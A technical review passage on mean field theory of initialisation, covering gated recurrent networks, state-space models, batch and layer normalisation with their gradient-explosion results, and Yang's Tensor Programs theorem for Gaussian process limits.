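The next experiment used a task that depends entirely on memory. The network sees a whole MNIST digit at the first step and random noise for the next 10 to 1,000 steps, after which it must name the digit. The noise is different for every example, so $c_x=0$. With untied weights, the longest sequences on which a network could learn closely matched the predicted time scale. With tied weights, the results deviated clearly from the predicted values, although the best settings lay in roughly the same region. The tied result is the one that matters in practice, because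 an untied network has a separate matrix for every step and is really a deep feedforward network.

The minimalRNN learned long sequences over a much wider range of settings after 100 training steps than the vanilla network did after 1,000.

In a second task, the networks received the pixels of a digit over 196 or 784 steps. On the shorter version, a vanilla network with critical initialisation ($\chi_1=1$) reached 90 percent test accuracy after 750 updates, while one with $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_v^2=1$ needed more than 16,000. This is a factor of about 21, though Chen and colleagues call it two orders of magnitude. In the slower setting, the inputs push tanh towards its flat parts, which brings $\chi_1$ below 1 even though the setting looks critical. On the longer version, the vanilla network and the minimalRNN both failed without critical initialisation. With it, the minimalRNN trained about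 three times as fast as the vanilla network.

Orthogonal weights sped up the vanilla network considerably and made no noticeable difference to the minimalRNN, as the Jacobians suggest.

The simple gate also works adequately on a modest language task. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, the minimalRNN with 20 million parameters reached a perplexity of 89.9 (lower is better). This was close to the 89.8 of a GRU, a standard gated network of the same size, but worse than the 83.8 of an LSTM, another standard gated network of that size.

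### LSTMs and GRUs

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and keeps a separate memory cell $m$ for each neuron:

$$m^t=f^t\,m^{t-1}+i^t\tanh(r^t).$$

The forget gate $f$ scales the old content, the input gate $i$ scales the new content, and an output gate controls how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is simpler. Its update gate balances old content against new, and its reset gate limits how much the old state influences the new content.

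Gilboa, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs*, derived maps for the LSTM and the GRU, again with untied weights. They also treated the peephole LSTM, whose gates read the memory cell directly. For the GRU and the peephole LSTM, the correlation map has at most one stable fixed point. The ordinary LSTM is harder to analyse because its memory cell contains products of ever more gates and is not Gaussian even at infinite width. The cell's distribution has heavy tails and no closed formula, so Gilboa and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly sampling random gate values.

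They repeated the test with a digit followed by noise, training GRUs for 1,000 iterations and LSTMs for 2,000. With untied weights, the border between success and failure followed multiples of the predicted time scale, around $3\xi_c$ to $6\xi_c$. With tied weights, networks still tended to do better where the predicted time scale was long, but the border moved.

The theory suggests a large forget bias and very small recurrent weights. For the peephole LSTM, Gilboa and colleagues chose a forget bias of 5 and $\sigma_w^2=10^{-5}$ for every recurrent matrix, and initialised the input weights to zero. The standard choice is a forget bias of 1 with orthogonal recurrent weights. With recurrent weights as small as theirs, the gate-only estimate of memory is nearly exact and gives about 74 steps. For a forget bias of 1 it gives 1.6 steps, although the larger recurrent weights of a standard LSTM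 lengthen the memory.

The two initialisations were compared on versions of the MNIST task lengthened by repeating pixels and joining several digits. Both worked equally well on short sequences. On longer ones, networks with the new initialisation trained orders of magnitude faster, and on the longest, the standard initialisation failed completely.

The gains in final accuracy were smaller. The critical LSTM reached 98.9 percent on digits read pixel by pixel, compared with 98.6 for a standard LSTM, and 61.8 percent on CIFAR-10 images read three pixels at a time, compared with 58.8. The standard results came from other researchers' papers, so the comparison is not tightly controlled. The CIFAR-10 result is also poor evidence for long memory, because the critical LSTM's initialisation had a forget bias of only 1 and a time scale far shorter than the sequence's 1,024 steps. Gilboa and colleagues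 suggest that part of the sequence may be enough to classify the image.

### What the different gates do

Later work again analysed networks as dynamical systems, now to identify each gate's role. In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) found that the GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate create slow modes, patterns of activity that change very little from step to step. The other gates control how large the eigenvalues of the one-step Jacobian can become, and so how unstable the network is.

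In *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020) added two gates to the 1988 model:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt}=z_i\left[-h_i+\sum_jW_{ij}\,r_j\tanh(h_j)\right].$$

The update gate $z$ sets how fast a neuron's state changes, and the output gate $r$ scales the signal the neuron sends to others. Each gate depends on the network's activity through its own random weights. Without biases, the output gates are half open at rest, so the resting state becomes unstable at $\sigma_w=2$ instead of 1.

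If the update gates act like switches, either fully open or fully closed, many neurons hold their values. For $\sigma_w$ between 2 and about 6.2, the network is then marginally stable, so disturbances in some directions neither grow nor fade. An input along one of these directions leaves a trace long after it ends. Earlier models needed exact tuning or special symmetries to store an input in this way, whereas this network can do so over a broad range of $\sigma_w$. With realistic gates, which are steep but not perfect switches, a slight instability remains and eventually erases the trace.

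When $\sigma_w$ lies between about 1.63 and 2, a steep output gate can make chaos appear abruptly while the resting state is still stable. A constant input can then push a quiet network into strong chaos, whereas in networks without gates, inputs usually make the activity less chaotic.

*A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the condition for instability to a formula that gives the right weight scale directly from the biases. In a test, a reservoir (a random recurrent network in which only the output layer learns) predicted a chaotic time series best at the weight scale given by the formula.

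### Heavy-tailed weights

All these results assume weights without extreme outliers. Connection strengths in the brain are much more uneven, and a few are very strong. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied tanh networks whose weights follow Lévy stable distributions. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how heavy the tails are. The distribution is Gaussian at $\alpha=2$, and outliers become more frequent as $\alpha$ decreases. The weights have the scale $g/N^{1/\alpha}$, where $g$ is the gain.

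At infinite width and $\alpha<2$, mean field theory predicts that the resting state is unstable at every gain. Finite networks instead have a quiet phase, which ends in a sharp transition at a critical gain. The critical gain falls as the network grows, because a larger network is likely to contain a larger outlier, but only as $1/(\ln N)^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, going from 100 neurons to 10,000 should roughly halve it. Networks of practical size are therefore far from the infinite limit.

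The derivation assumes that the weights are redrawn at every step, as in the untied approximation. In simulations with fixed weights at $\alpha=1$, each linearised network also had a sharp transition, but its position varied between draws of the weights and clustered around the prediction. Above the transition, heavy-tailed networks stay close to the edge of chaos over a wider range of gains than Gaussian ones. Their chaotic activity also has fewer dimensions, so Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness and richness.

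### When tied weights matter

The untied approximation works well because, at infinite width, the covariances within a single time step obey the same closed recursion for tied and untied Gaussian weights. Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks* by deriving the equations for both cases. If the output depends only on the last step, the two networks therefore become the same Gaussian process. A general theorem from 2019 had already shown that many architectures, including recurrent ones, become Gaussian processes.

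Tied weights create correlations between different time steps, which matter if the network gives an output at every step. These correlations vanish if the activation function is odd, the only input comes at the first step, and the biases are either absent or drawn again at each step. In simulations with ReLU activations and 15 or more steps, recurrent networks approached the infinite-width limit more slowly than deep networks.

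The limit holds for a fixed number of steps, and a long sequence can outrun it. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, calculated the effect exactly for a linear network, $h^t=Wh^{t-1}$, with complex Gaussian weights and $\sigma_w^2=1$. If the mean square of the state starts at 1, then after $k$ steps its average over random draws is

$$\frac{N}{(k+1)(k+2)}\left[\prod_{j=1}^{k+1}\left(1+\frac jN\right)-\prod_{j=1}^{k+1}\left(1-\frac jN\right)\right].$$

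With untied weights it would stay at 1. With 400 neurons and tied weights, the formula gives 1.05 after 20 steps, 1.8 after 40, 9.5 after 60 and about 145 after 80. The growth becomes noticeable when $k$ is comparable to $\sqrt N$, which is 20 here. In feedforward networks the infinite-width theory holds until the depth is comparable to $N$, and even then the average stays stable while the fluctuations grow. The average squared gradient in the linear recurrent network follows the same formula going backwards.

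Reusing one matrix strengthens the same directions at every step, so small excesses compound. With real Gaussian weights, the growth is at least as fast. In Seleznova's simulations, recurrent ReLU networks grew faster still, while the same networks with a new matrix at each step stayed close to 1. A tanh network cannot explode like this because its outputs are bounded, so the $\sqrt N$ rule does not transfer directly to the experiments of Chen and colleagues. The rule does show that agreement at a few dozen steps does not guarantee agreement at a thousand.

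Bar, Seleznova and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* that about $\sqrt N$ steps are enough for instability. They proposed shrinking the weights by a small amount that depends on the width, so that the largest eigenvalue of $W$ falls just below 1.

### State-space models

Linear recurrences have returned to use in state-space models, which process long sequences more cheaply than transformers. The best known is Mamba. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) writes out its central layer, which for each input channel keeps a small state vector $s^t$:

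$$s^t=A^t s^{t-1}+B^t x^t,\qquad y^t=C^t\cdot s^t .$$

There is no activation function between steps. The matrix $A^t$ acts as a forget gate, and in Mamba it is diagonal, so each component of the state decays independently. Seleznova's result assumes a dense random $W$, so it does not apply to Mamba as it stands.

Suppose one component of a diagonal recurrence decays by a constant factor $a$ at each step and receives independent inputs with mean square 1, so $s^t=a\,s^{t-1}+x^t$. Its memory lasts about $-1/\ln a$ steps, and its mean square settles at $1/(1-a^2)$. With $a=0.99$, the memory lasts about 100 steps and the mean square is about 50. With $a=0.999$, they rise to about 1,000 steps and 500. Memory and signal size grow together unless the layer scales down its inputs, as the minimalRNN does with the factor $1-u$.

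*Mamba Modulation* (2025) links this problem to Mamba's difficulties on inputs longer than those it was trained on. As the input gets longer, the state can explode if the transition matrix's eigenvalues are close to 1, and vanish if they are close to 0. The paper proposes rescaling the transition matrix to keep the size of the state stable.

The initial decay also affects what a model can learn. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) starts from the observation that $A$ controls how much history the state holds. With no decay, the output at step $t$ is a sum over all earlier inputs, each weighted by $C^t\cdot B^{t'}$. This is a simple form of attention, the operation transformers use to compare items in a sequence. The proposed initialisation starts the layer close to this no-decay case. It also chooses the weights that produce $B$ and $C$ so that $W_C^TW_B\approx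 I$, which gives similar items larger weights from the start and helps the model learn to copy and recall earlier parts of its input.

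## Networks with batch or layer normalisation

The networks so far rely on well-chosen initial weights to keep their signals at a reasonable size. A normalisation layer measures the signals as they pass through and rescales them. Let $h_{i,a}$ be the pre-activation of neuron $i$ for example $a$. Layer normalisation takes one example at a time and computes

$$\hat h_{i,a}=\frac{h_{i,a}-m_a}{s_a},$$

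where $m_a$ and $s_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of that example's pre-activations over the $N$ neurons of the layer. Batch normalisation takes one neuron at a time and computes

$$\hat h_{i,a}=\frac{h_{i,a}-m_i}{s_i},$$

where $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's pre-activations over a batch, the $B$ examples that the network processes together. ($B$ no longer means the growth factor of a residual network.) Both methods then multiply by a scale $\gamma$ and add a shift $\beta$. The network learns these two numbers, usually starting from 1 and 0.

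### Layer normalisation at infinite width

The mean and variance in layer normalisation are averages over $N$ neurons, so in a wide layer they stop being random. The mean tends to 0 and the variance to the length $q$. Layer normalisation of the pre-activations therefore just divides by the fixed number $\sqrt q$, as Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, show. Each activation function then receives a standard Gaussian number $z$ whatever the weight variance, which gives

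$$q=\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi(z)^2+\sigma_b^2,\qquad \chi_1=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{q}\int Dz\,\phi'(z)^2 .$$

For ReLU both integrals are 1/2, so $\chi_1=\sigma_w^2/(\sigma_w^2+2\sigma_b^2)$. Without biases, $\chi_1=1$ for every weight variance, whereas a plain ReLU network has $\chi_1=1$ only at $\sigma_w^2=2$. The correlation map is the same as in the plain network, however, so the correlation between two inputs still approaches 1 just as slowly.

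For tanh the integrals are about 0.394 and 0.464, so the edge of chaos is at $\sigma_b^2\approx0.07\,\sigma_w^2$. Away from the edge, $\chi_1$ stays closer to 1 than in a plain network and never exceeds 1.18. At $\sigma_w^2=4$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, layer normalisation lengthens the depth scale of gradients from 3.4 layers to about 7.6.

### A recursion for the whole batch

The averages in batch normalisation run over $B$ examples, so they stay random however wide the layer is. They also make each example's signal depend on the other examples in the batch. To deal with this, Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, treat the batch as a single input. For one neuron, collect the $B$ pre-activations in a vector $h$. Batch normalisation followed by the activation function is then a function of the whole vector,

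$$\mathcal B_\phi(h)=\phi\!\left(\sqrt B\,\frac{Gh}{|Gh|}\right),$$

where the matrix $G$ subtracts the mean. In a wide layer the vectors of different neurons are independent Gaussian draws with the same $B\times B$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and

$$\Sigma^l=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\mathcal B_\phi(h)\,\mathcal B_\phi(h)^T\right]+\sigma_b^2\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T,\qquad h\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma^{l-1}).$$

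In a convolutional network the recursion had to follow every pair of positions. Here it has to follow every pair of examples.

The variances $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ have no effect after the next normalisation. Larger weights increase $h$ and its standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels when the normalisation divides one by the other. A bias adds the same number to all examples, and the normalisation subtracts it. Varying $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ therefore can no longer locate an edge of chaos.

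### The symmetric fixed point

For most common activation functions, $\Sigma$ converges to a fixed point where every example has the same length $q^*$ and every pair has the same correlation $c^*$, so all examples are equally far apart. The $B$ normalised pre-activations of a neuron add up to zero, so any two of them have correlation $-1/(B-1)$ at this fixed point. In a linear network, $c^*$ has the same value.

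In a ReLU network, $c^*$ is the value of the plain ReLU correlation map at $-1/(B-1)$. For large batches, $c^*$ is close to $1/\pi\approx0.318$. In each layer, the activation function gives all examples a common part and the next normalisation subtracts it, so correlations do not rise towards 1 as they do in a plain ReLU network. But every pair ends up with the same correlation, so a deep network still loses the information about which inputs were similar.

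Yang and colleagues sort small deviations from the fixed point into three kinds. A change in the overall length disappears after one layer, because the normalisation divides it out. Differences in length between examples and differences in correlation between pairs each shrink by their own factor at every layer. For ReLU with a batch size of $B=100$, their formulas give factors of 0.978 and 0.716, so the differences in length decay over about 44 layers and the differences in correlation over about 3. As the batch size grows, the first factor approaches 1, so convergence takes longer.

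The symmetric fixed point can also be unstable. If the activation function grows fast enough, as high powers of ReLU do, a few examples end up with much larger signals than the rest of the batch. Yang and colleagues proved that linear networks converge to the symmetric fixed point, and observed in simulations that networks with ReLU, tanh and other common activation functions do too.

They also show that two different batches lose their correlation exponentially fast with depth. In one demonstration, they sent two batches of 64 points through a random linear network with batch normalisation. The batches differed in only one point but grew steadily less alike with each layer. A large response to a small change in the input also means large gradients.

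### Why gradients explode

In a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and a large batch, the weights and activation function together preserve the squared gradient on average, as in the plain network. At the fixed point, $q^*=1$ and the variance of a neuron's pre-activation over the batch is $q^*(1-c^*)=1-1/\pi\approx0.68$. Batch normalisation divides by the square root of this variance, so during backpropagation it multiplies the squared gradient by $1/0.68\approx1.47$ in every layer.

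For large batches and any activation function, the growth factor is

$$\frac{\int Dz\,\phi'(z)^2}{\int Dz\,\phi(z)^2-\left(\int Dz\,\phi(z)\right)^2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of $\phi(z)$. By a standard inequality for Gaussian variables, it cannot exceed the numerator, and the two are equal only if $\phi$ is linear. Under layer normalisation, the denominator contains the full mean square of $\phi$ plus a contribution from the biases, so a suitable bias variance can bring $\chi_1$ down to 1.

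Small batches make the growth worse. The standard deviation $s_i$ then varies more between neurons, and the average of $1/s_i^2$ is larger than 1 divided by the average of $s_i^2$. As a result, gradients grow even in a linear network, by a factor of

$$\frac{B-2}{B-3}$$

per layer. For ReLU, let $f$ and $f'$ be the value and slope of the plain correlation map at $-1/(B-1)$. The factor is

$$\frac{1}{B-3}\left(\frac{B-1+f'}{1-f}-1\right).$$

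| Batch size | ReLU, factor per layer | Linear, factor per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.08 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| 32 | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| infinite | 1.47 | 1 |

With $B=100$, fifty ReLU layers multiply the squared gradient by $1.483^{50}$, or about 365 million, and so multiply the gradient by about 19,000. Fifty linear layers multiply the squared gradient by only 1.7.

To prove growth for every activation function, Yang and colleagues expand $\phi$ in Gegenbauer polynomials, which play the same role on a sphere as sine waves do on a circle. The part of degree $k$ has a growth factor of $k(k+B-3)/(B-3)$, and the network's factor is a weighted average over all degrees from 1 upwards. The smallest factor, that of the linear part ($k=1$), is greater than 1, so no choice of activation function or weight variance can stop the explosion. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which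 introduced the method, conjectured that it might bring the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1. Yang and colleagues' result refutes this conjecture for networks at initialisation.

The theorem requires at least four examples per batch, Gaussian weights and convergence to the symmetric fixed point. It also relies on the gradient independence assumption, which nobody had proved for batch normalisation, because its derivative becomes infinite when all of a neuron's pre-activations are equal. In simulations of 200 ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, gradients grew as predicted.

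Labatie reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Each neuron projects the signal onto one random direction, and batch normalisation gives all these directions the same variance. It therefore amplifies directions in which the signal hardly varies, along with any noise in them. In his simulations of 200-layer networks, sensitivity to noise grew exponentially with depth.

### How deep these networks train

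Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 384 neurons per layer and various depths and batch sizes. On MNIST, networks deeper than about 50 layers did not train at any batch size. The maximum trainable depth roughly followed 16 times the depth scale of the gradient explosion. This product is about 30 layers at $B=10$ and 41 at $B=100$. The factor of 16 is empirical, like the factors of 6 and 12 for plain networks.

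The trainable region was nearly the same with RMSProp and on CIFAR-10. It also hardly changed when the networks were trained on batches of 1,000 images, with the normalisation computed over smaller groups. The noise in the gradient estimate was the same throughout this last experiment, so the batch size matters through the normalisation.

A more linear activation function slows the gradient explosion. For ReLU, starting with a positive shift $\beta$ puts most pre-activations on the sloping part of the function. With $\beta=2$ and a large batch, the formula above gives a growth factor of 1.02 instead of 1.47. For tanh, a small scale $\gamma$ keeps the pre-activations near zero, where the function is almost linear. Both changes greatly increased the trainable depth, as predicted.

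A third method increases $\epsilon$, a small constant that software adds to the variance to avoid division by zero. Yang and colleagues found a sharp transition near $\epsilon=1$, far above the usual $10^{-5}$, where gradients stopped exploding and very deep networks trained. At such values the layer hardly normalises, because once the signals are small compared with $\sqrt\epsilon$, it divides by nearly the same number every time. A tanh network then behaves like an unnormalised one with weight variance $1/\epsilon$ (taking $\sigma_w^2=1$), which has its edge of chaos at $\epsilon=1$.

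### What the first training step does

Networks of 10 to 50 layers train even though their gradients differ enormously between layers. This is because multiplying a layer's weights by a constant $a$ does not change its normalised output, as *Batch Normalization* already pointed out, so the gradient on those weights is divided by $a$.

If the first step makes an early layer's weights 1,000 times as large because their gradient was so large, their next gradient is 1,000 times smaller than it would otherwise have been. Yang and colleagues measured this effect in ReLU networks. Before training, the weights were the same size in all layers, but the gradients differed exponentially across layers. After one step, the weights differed exponentially and the gradients were about equal over many layers.

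This correction can overshoot. In the example, the gradient falls by a factor of a million relative to the weights, so the layer hardly changes afterwards. In networks deeper than about 50 layers, the early layers stayed almost frozen. Yang and colleagues consider this the main reason such networks fail, apart from numerical problems.

The same property makes the learning rate less critical. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (Arora, Li and Lyu, 2018) proved that gradient descent with a fixed learning rate for these weights approaches a point where the gradient is zero. After $T$ steps, the gradient is at most of order $T^{-1/2}$, which matches the best bound for a well-tuned learning rate. This result concerns long runs, so it does not rule out a bad start in a very deep network.

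### Why normalisation helps in practice

Batch normalisation became popular because it makes training easier, and two studies from 2018 found that it makes gradients smaller or more stable. These findings come from different networks and comparisons than the explosion theorem, so they do not contradict it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, trained VGG, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, the gradient changed much less along the direction of a training step, so larger steps were safe. VGG networks usually have at most 19 layers, well within the depths that Yang and colleagues could train. The measurements cover all of training, not only the random initialisation.

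The theorem of Santurkar and colleagues also allows gradients to grow. When one normalisation layer is added to a network, the theorem bounds the new squared gradient by $\gamma^2/s_i^2$ times the old one, minus two nonnegative terms. They note that $s_i$ tends to be large in practice, which makes the bound small. In the random ReLU stack, however, $s_i^2$ is 0.68 and $\gamma$ is 1, so $\gamma^2/s_i^2$ is 1.47 in every layer.

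They further claimed, in a lemma, that batch normalisation gives a better starting point because the nearest optimum is closer to the initial weights. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refute the lemma as stated, using one linear neuron and three examples. They start the neuron at the optimum of the ordinary loss. If the lemma were true, this would also be an optimum of the normalised loss, but the gradient there is not zero. The paper's title overstates the result, since one counterexample cannot show that batch normalisation never improves an initialisation.

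In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) studied a residual network with 110 layers. Without normalisation, they had to lower the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes through the data instead of 165. At initialisation, the gradients in a middle layer were almost a hundred times larger without normalisation than with it. But signals and gradients already grow almost exponentially in their baseline, a residual network without normalisation, unlike in the baseline for the explosion theorem, which is a plain network on the edge of chaos.

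### Normalisation inside residual branches

Residual networks usually apply normalisation on the branch and not on the skip connection. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, analyse how this affects the signal. If each branch consists of a ReLU and one weight matrix with $\sigma_w^2=2$, the stream's variance doubles in every block without normalisation, so it grows exponentially, as in the ReLU residual networks above.

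If the branch first normalises its input, its output has a variance of about 1, so the stream's variance grows only linearly with depth $l$. The normalisation must then divide the stream by about $\sqrt l$ to bring its variance back to 1. Later branches therefore contribute less and less relative to the stream, and most blocks in a deep network nearly copy their input.

The same division slows the growth of the gradient. If a normalised layer in a plain stack multiplies the squared gradient by $r$, the branch of block $l$ multiplies it by only about $r/l$. The whole block multiplies it by $1+r/l$, and $L$ blocks together multiply it by roughly $L^r$. With $r=1.47$, the squared gradient grows by a factor of several hundred over 100 blocks, compared with about $4\times10^{16}$ in a plain stack. Labatie proves that sensitivity to noise also grows as a power of depth in batch-normalised residual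 networks.

Normalisation thus acts like a branch factor of $1/\sqrt l$. This factor narrowly fails Hayou and colleagues' condition for bounded gradients, because the sum of the squared factors, $1+1/2+1/3+\dots$, grows like $\ln L$.

The calculation is the same for layer normalisation, with $\chi_1$ in place of $r$. Doshi and colleagues conclude that a full skip connection combined with layer normalisation avoids exponential growth for any weight and bias variances. They trained 100-block MLP-Mixers, which are image networks made of fully connected layers. With full skip connections, the networks trained well from a range of initialisations, but when the skip connections passed on only half the signal, they did so only near the edge of chaos.

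De and Smith tested their explanation by removing batch normalisation and multiplying each branch by a learnable number instead. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for residual networks of three depths, where $d$ is the number of blocks:

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| No normalisation, branch factor 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |
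| Branch factor starts at $1/\sqrt d$ | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Branch factor starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Each block's output divided by $\sqrt2$ | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |

In the last row, dividing by $\sqrt2$ stops the signal from growing but leaves the branch as large as the skip connection, and the 1,000-layer network still failed. A stable signal was therefore not enough, and the branches also had to be small.

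De and Smith also dispute the claim of Bjorck and colleagues that batch normalisation helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. In a 16-layer network trained with small batches, the best learning rate was about the same with and without normalisation, but the normalised network was more accurate. With large batches, normalised networks did benefit from larger learning rates. On ImageNet with batches of 256, batch normalisation gave 75.0 percent accuracy and the learnable branch factor gave 74.9 percent. With batches of 4,096, they gave 74.9 and 70.8 percent respectively.

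Depth probably explains much of the disagreement. Without normalisation, signals exploded in the 110-layer network of Bjorck and colleagues, which would require a tiny learning rate at any batch size. Small branches prevent this explosion, so the tiny learning rate seems to be more a result of the exploding signals than the underlying cause.

### Orthogonal weights without explosion

Plain networks with batch normalisation can also avoid the explosion if the theorem's conditions do not hold. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a network with random orthogonal weights and linear activations. The batch size equals the width, the inputs in the batch are linearly independent, and the normalisation divides by the size of the signal without subtracting the mean.

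In this network, the signals of different examples approach perpendicularity exponentially fast with depth. Every neuron then has the same signal size over the batch. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, variation in that size between neurons makes gradients grow in a linear network, and here that variation disappears. Each successive layer adds less to the logarithm of the gradient, so its expected value stays below a bound that does not depend on depth.

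The bound is numerically useless because it grows like the fifth power of the width, but measured gradients stayed small. They did explode when a batch contained repeated images, which violates the linear independence assumption. Subtracting the mean, as ordinary batch normalisation does, made no difference in the experiments.

The proof does not extend to nonlinear activation functions. For tanh and sine, Meterez and colleagues reduce the scale of the pre-activations from layer to layer so that the total growth stays bounded. In experiments with 100 neurons per layer and batches of 100, training accuracy depended little on depth. These networks also performed much better than linear ones, so the scaling had not made them linear.

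### Normalisation and the first predictions

An untrained classifier can assign nearly all inputs to the same class. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how normalisation affects this bias in fully connected ReLU networks. If the normalisation comes after the activation function, the untrained network divides its predictions roughly evenly between the classes. If it comes before, as is common, the network often favours one class, by an amount that depends on its depth and the kind of normalisation.

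The fixed points above suggest why. With batch normalisation before ReLU, the outputs for any two examples have a correlation of about 0.32, so all examples share a random offset that pushes them towards one class. With layer normalisation before ReLU and no biases, the correlation rises towards 1 with depth, and the shared offset eventually outweighs the differences between examples. Batch normalisation after the activation function subtracts the offset just before the output layer.

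Francazi and colleagues found that a biased start also affects training. In networks without normalisation, they compared biased and balanced random starts on data with the same number of examples in each class. After a biased start, accuracy on the two classes diverged early in training, much as it does when one class is rare in the data. Overall accuracy then mostly reflected the favoured class, which could mislead anyone who chooses settings from short training runs.

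## The theorem that covers many architectures at once

In 2019, Greg Yang proved that random networks of many architectures become Gaussian processes as their width grows. Schoenholz and colleagues had guessed in 2017 that many architectures also share the boundary between order and chaos found in fully connected networks. Yang's proof does not settle that guess, because a network can have a Gaussian process limit whether it is ordered, chaotic or has no such boundary.

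### What "the same limit" means

The guess rested on an analogy with renormalisation, which physicists use to study how a system looks at coarser and coarser scales. They had found that a critical point can control a system's behaviour even far from the idealised critical case. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that, in the same way, a broad class of architectures "will be controlled by the fully-connected mean field critical point". Read literally, this is a claim about the curve $\chi_1=1$ in the plane of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. It also concerns great depth, because the two phases differ in the value that the correlation between inputs approaches after many layers.

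*Tensor Programs I* (Yang, 2019) instead fixes the depth and lets the width grow. The outputs for any finite set of inputs then become jointly Gaussian for all the architectures, but each architecture has its own kernel. The theorem does not determine how that kernel changes with depth, so finding the phases still requires studying each architecture's recursion separately.

### From one hidden layer to any architecture

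Neal's proof for one hidden layer uses the central limit theorem only once, since the output is a sum over independent neurons. Later proofs by Lee, Matthews, Novak, Garriga-Alonso and their colleagues cover deep fully connected and convolutional networks, but they require each layer to have its own weights, which rules out recurrent networks.

New architectures were appearing faster than anyone could write a separate proof for each. Yang published a general proof early in 2019, then simplified and strengthened it in *Tensor Programs I*. The results for recurrent networks, batch normalisation, layer normalisation and attention were new.

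The theorem also allows more activation functions than the earlier proofs. Matthews and colleagues required $|\phi(u)|$ to grow at most linearly. Yang requires only that it stay below $e^{C|u|^{2-\epsilon}+c}$ for some positive constants $C$, $c$ and $\epsilon$, and $\phi$ need not be smooth or even continuous. Some limit on growth is necessary because the Gaussian density falls like $e^{-u^2/2q}$. If $\phi(u)=e^{u^2}$, the mean of $\phi^2$ is infinite when $q\ge 1/4$.

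### Networks written as programs

To treat all architectures together, Yang defines a small language called NETSOR. A network becomes a list of instructions, each of which creates one new vector. The language has three types of variable:

- A-variables are random matrices with independent Gaussian entries of variance $\sigma_w^2/N$.
- G-variables are vectors whose entries become Gaussian in a wide network, such as biases and pre-activations.
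- H-variables are the results of applying a function to G-variables entry by entry, such as a layer's outputs. Every G-variable also counts as an H-variable.

Three rules create new variables. MatMul multiplies an H-variable by a matrix to give a G-variable. LinComb adds G-variables with fixed coefficients to give another G-variable. Nonlin applies a function entry by entry to one or more G-variables to give an H-variable.

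A fully connected layer takes three instructions: multiply by $W^l$, add the bias, and apply $\phi$. The program starts from $W^1x$ because the input $x$ is not random and has a fixed size. It ends with $v\cdot y/\sqrt N$, where $y$ is the last layer's output and $v$ is a vector of random output weights that appears nowhere else.

A program may use the same matrix any number of times, so weight sharing needs no extra rule. A convolutional network has one vector for each position in the image and one matrix for each offset in the filter. Batch normalisation is a function of $B$ vectors, one for each example in the batch, and $B$ stays fixed as $N$ grows.

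Layer normalisation needs an extension of the theorem because it divides by a standard deviation taken over all $N$ neurons, which changes with $N$. In the extended version, a function can depend on such averages, provided they converge and the function varies smoothly enough with them near their limits. The theorem would be false without the second condition. For example, suppose a function is 1 when $\theta u\neq0$ and 0 otherwise, with $\theta=1/N$. Its average over the entries $u$ of a Gaussian vector is 1 at every width, but setting $\theta$ to its limit of 0 gives an average of 0.

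### The recursion and the limit

The theorem assigns one Gaussian number $Z$ to each G-variable in the program. It represents the value of that vector at a typical neuron. The means and covariances of these numbers follow from the instructions. For two products with the same matrix,

$$\mu(Wx)=0,\qquad \Sigma(Wx,Wx')=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[Z^xZ^{x'}\right],$$

where $Z^x$ comes from applying the function that defines $x$ to the Gaussian numbers already known. Means and covariances of sums follow the usual rules. Products with two different matrices have covariance 0, as do a product and a bias.

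For a fully connected network, this reduces to the familiar recursion $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2)] + \sigma_b^2$. For a convolutional network, only terms with the same offset share a matrix, so the covariance recursion shifts both positions by the same offset.

If $g^1,\dots,g^M$ are all the G-variables in the program, then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\psi(g_i^1,\dots,g_i^M)\;\to\;\mathbb E\,\psi(Z^1,\dots,Z^M)$$

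with probability 1 as $N\to\infty$, for any function $\psi$ that satisfies the same growth condition as $\phi$. Choosing a product for $\psi$ gives the lengths and covariances of mean field theory.

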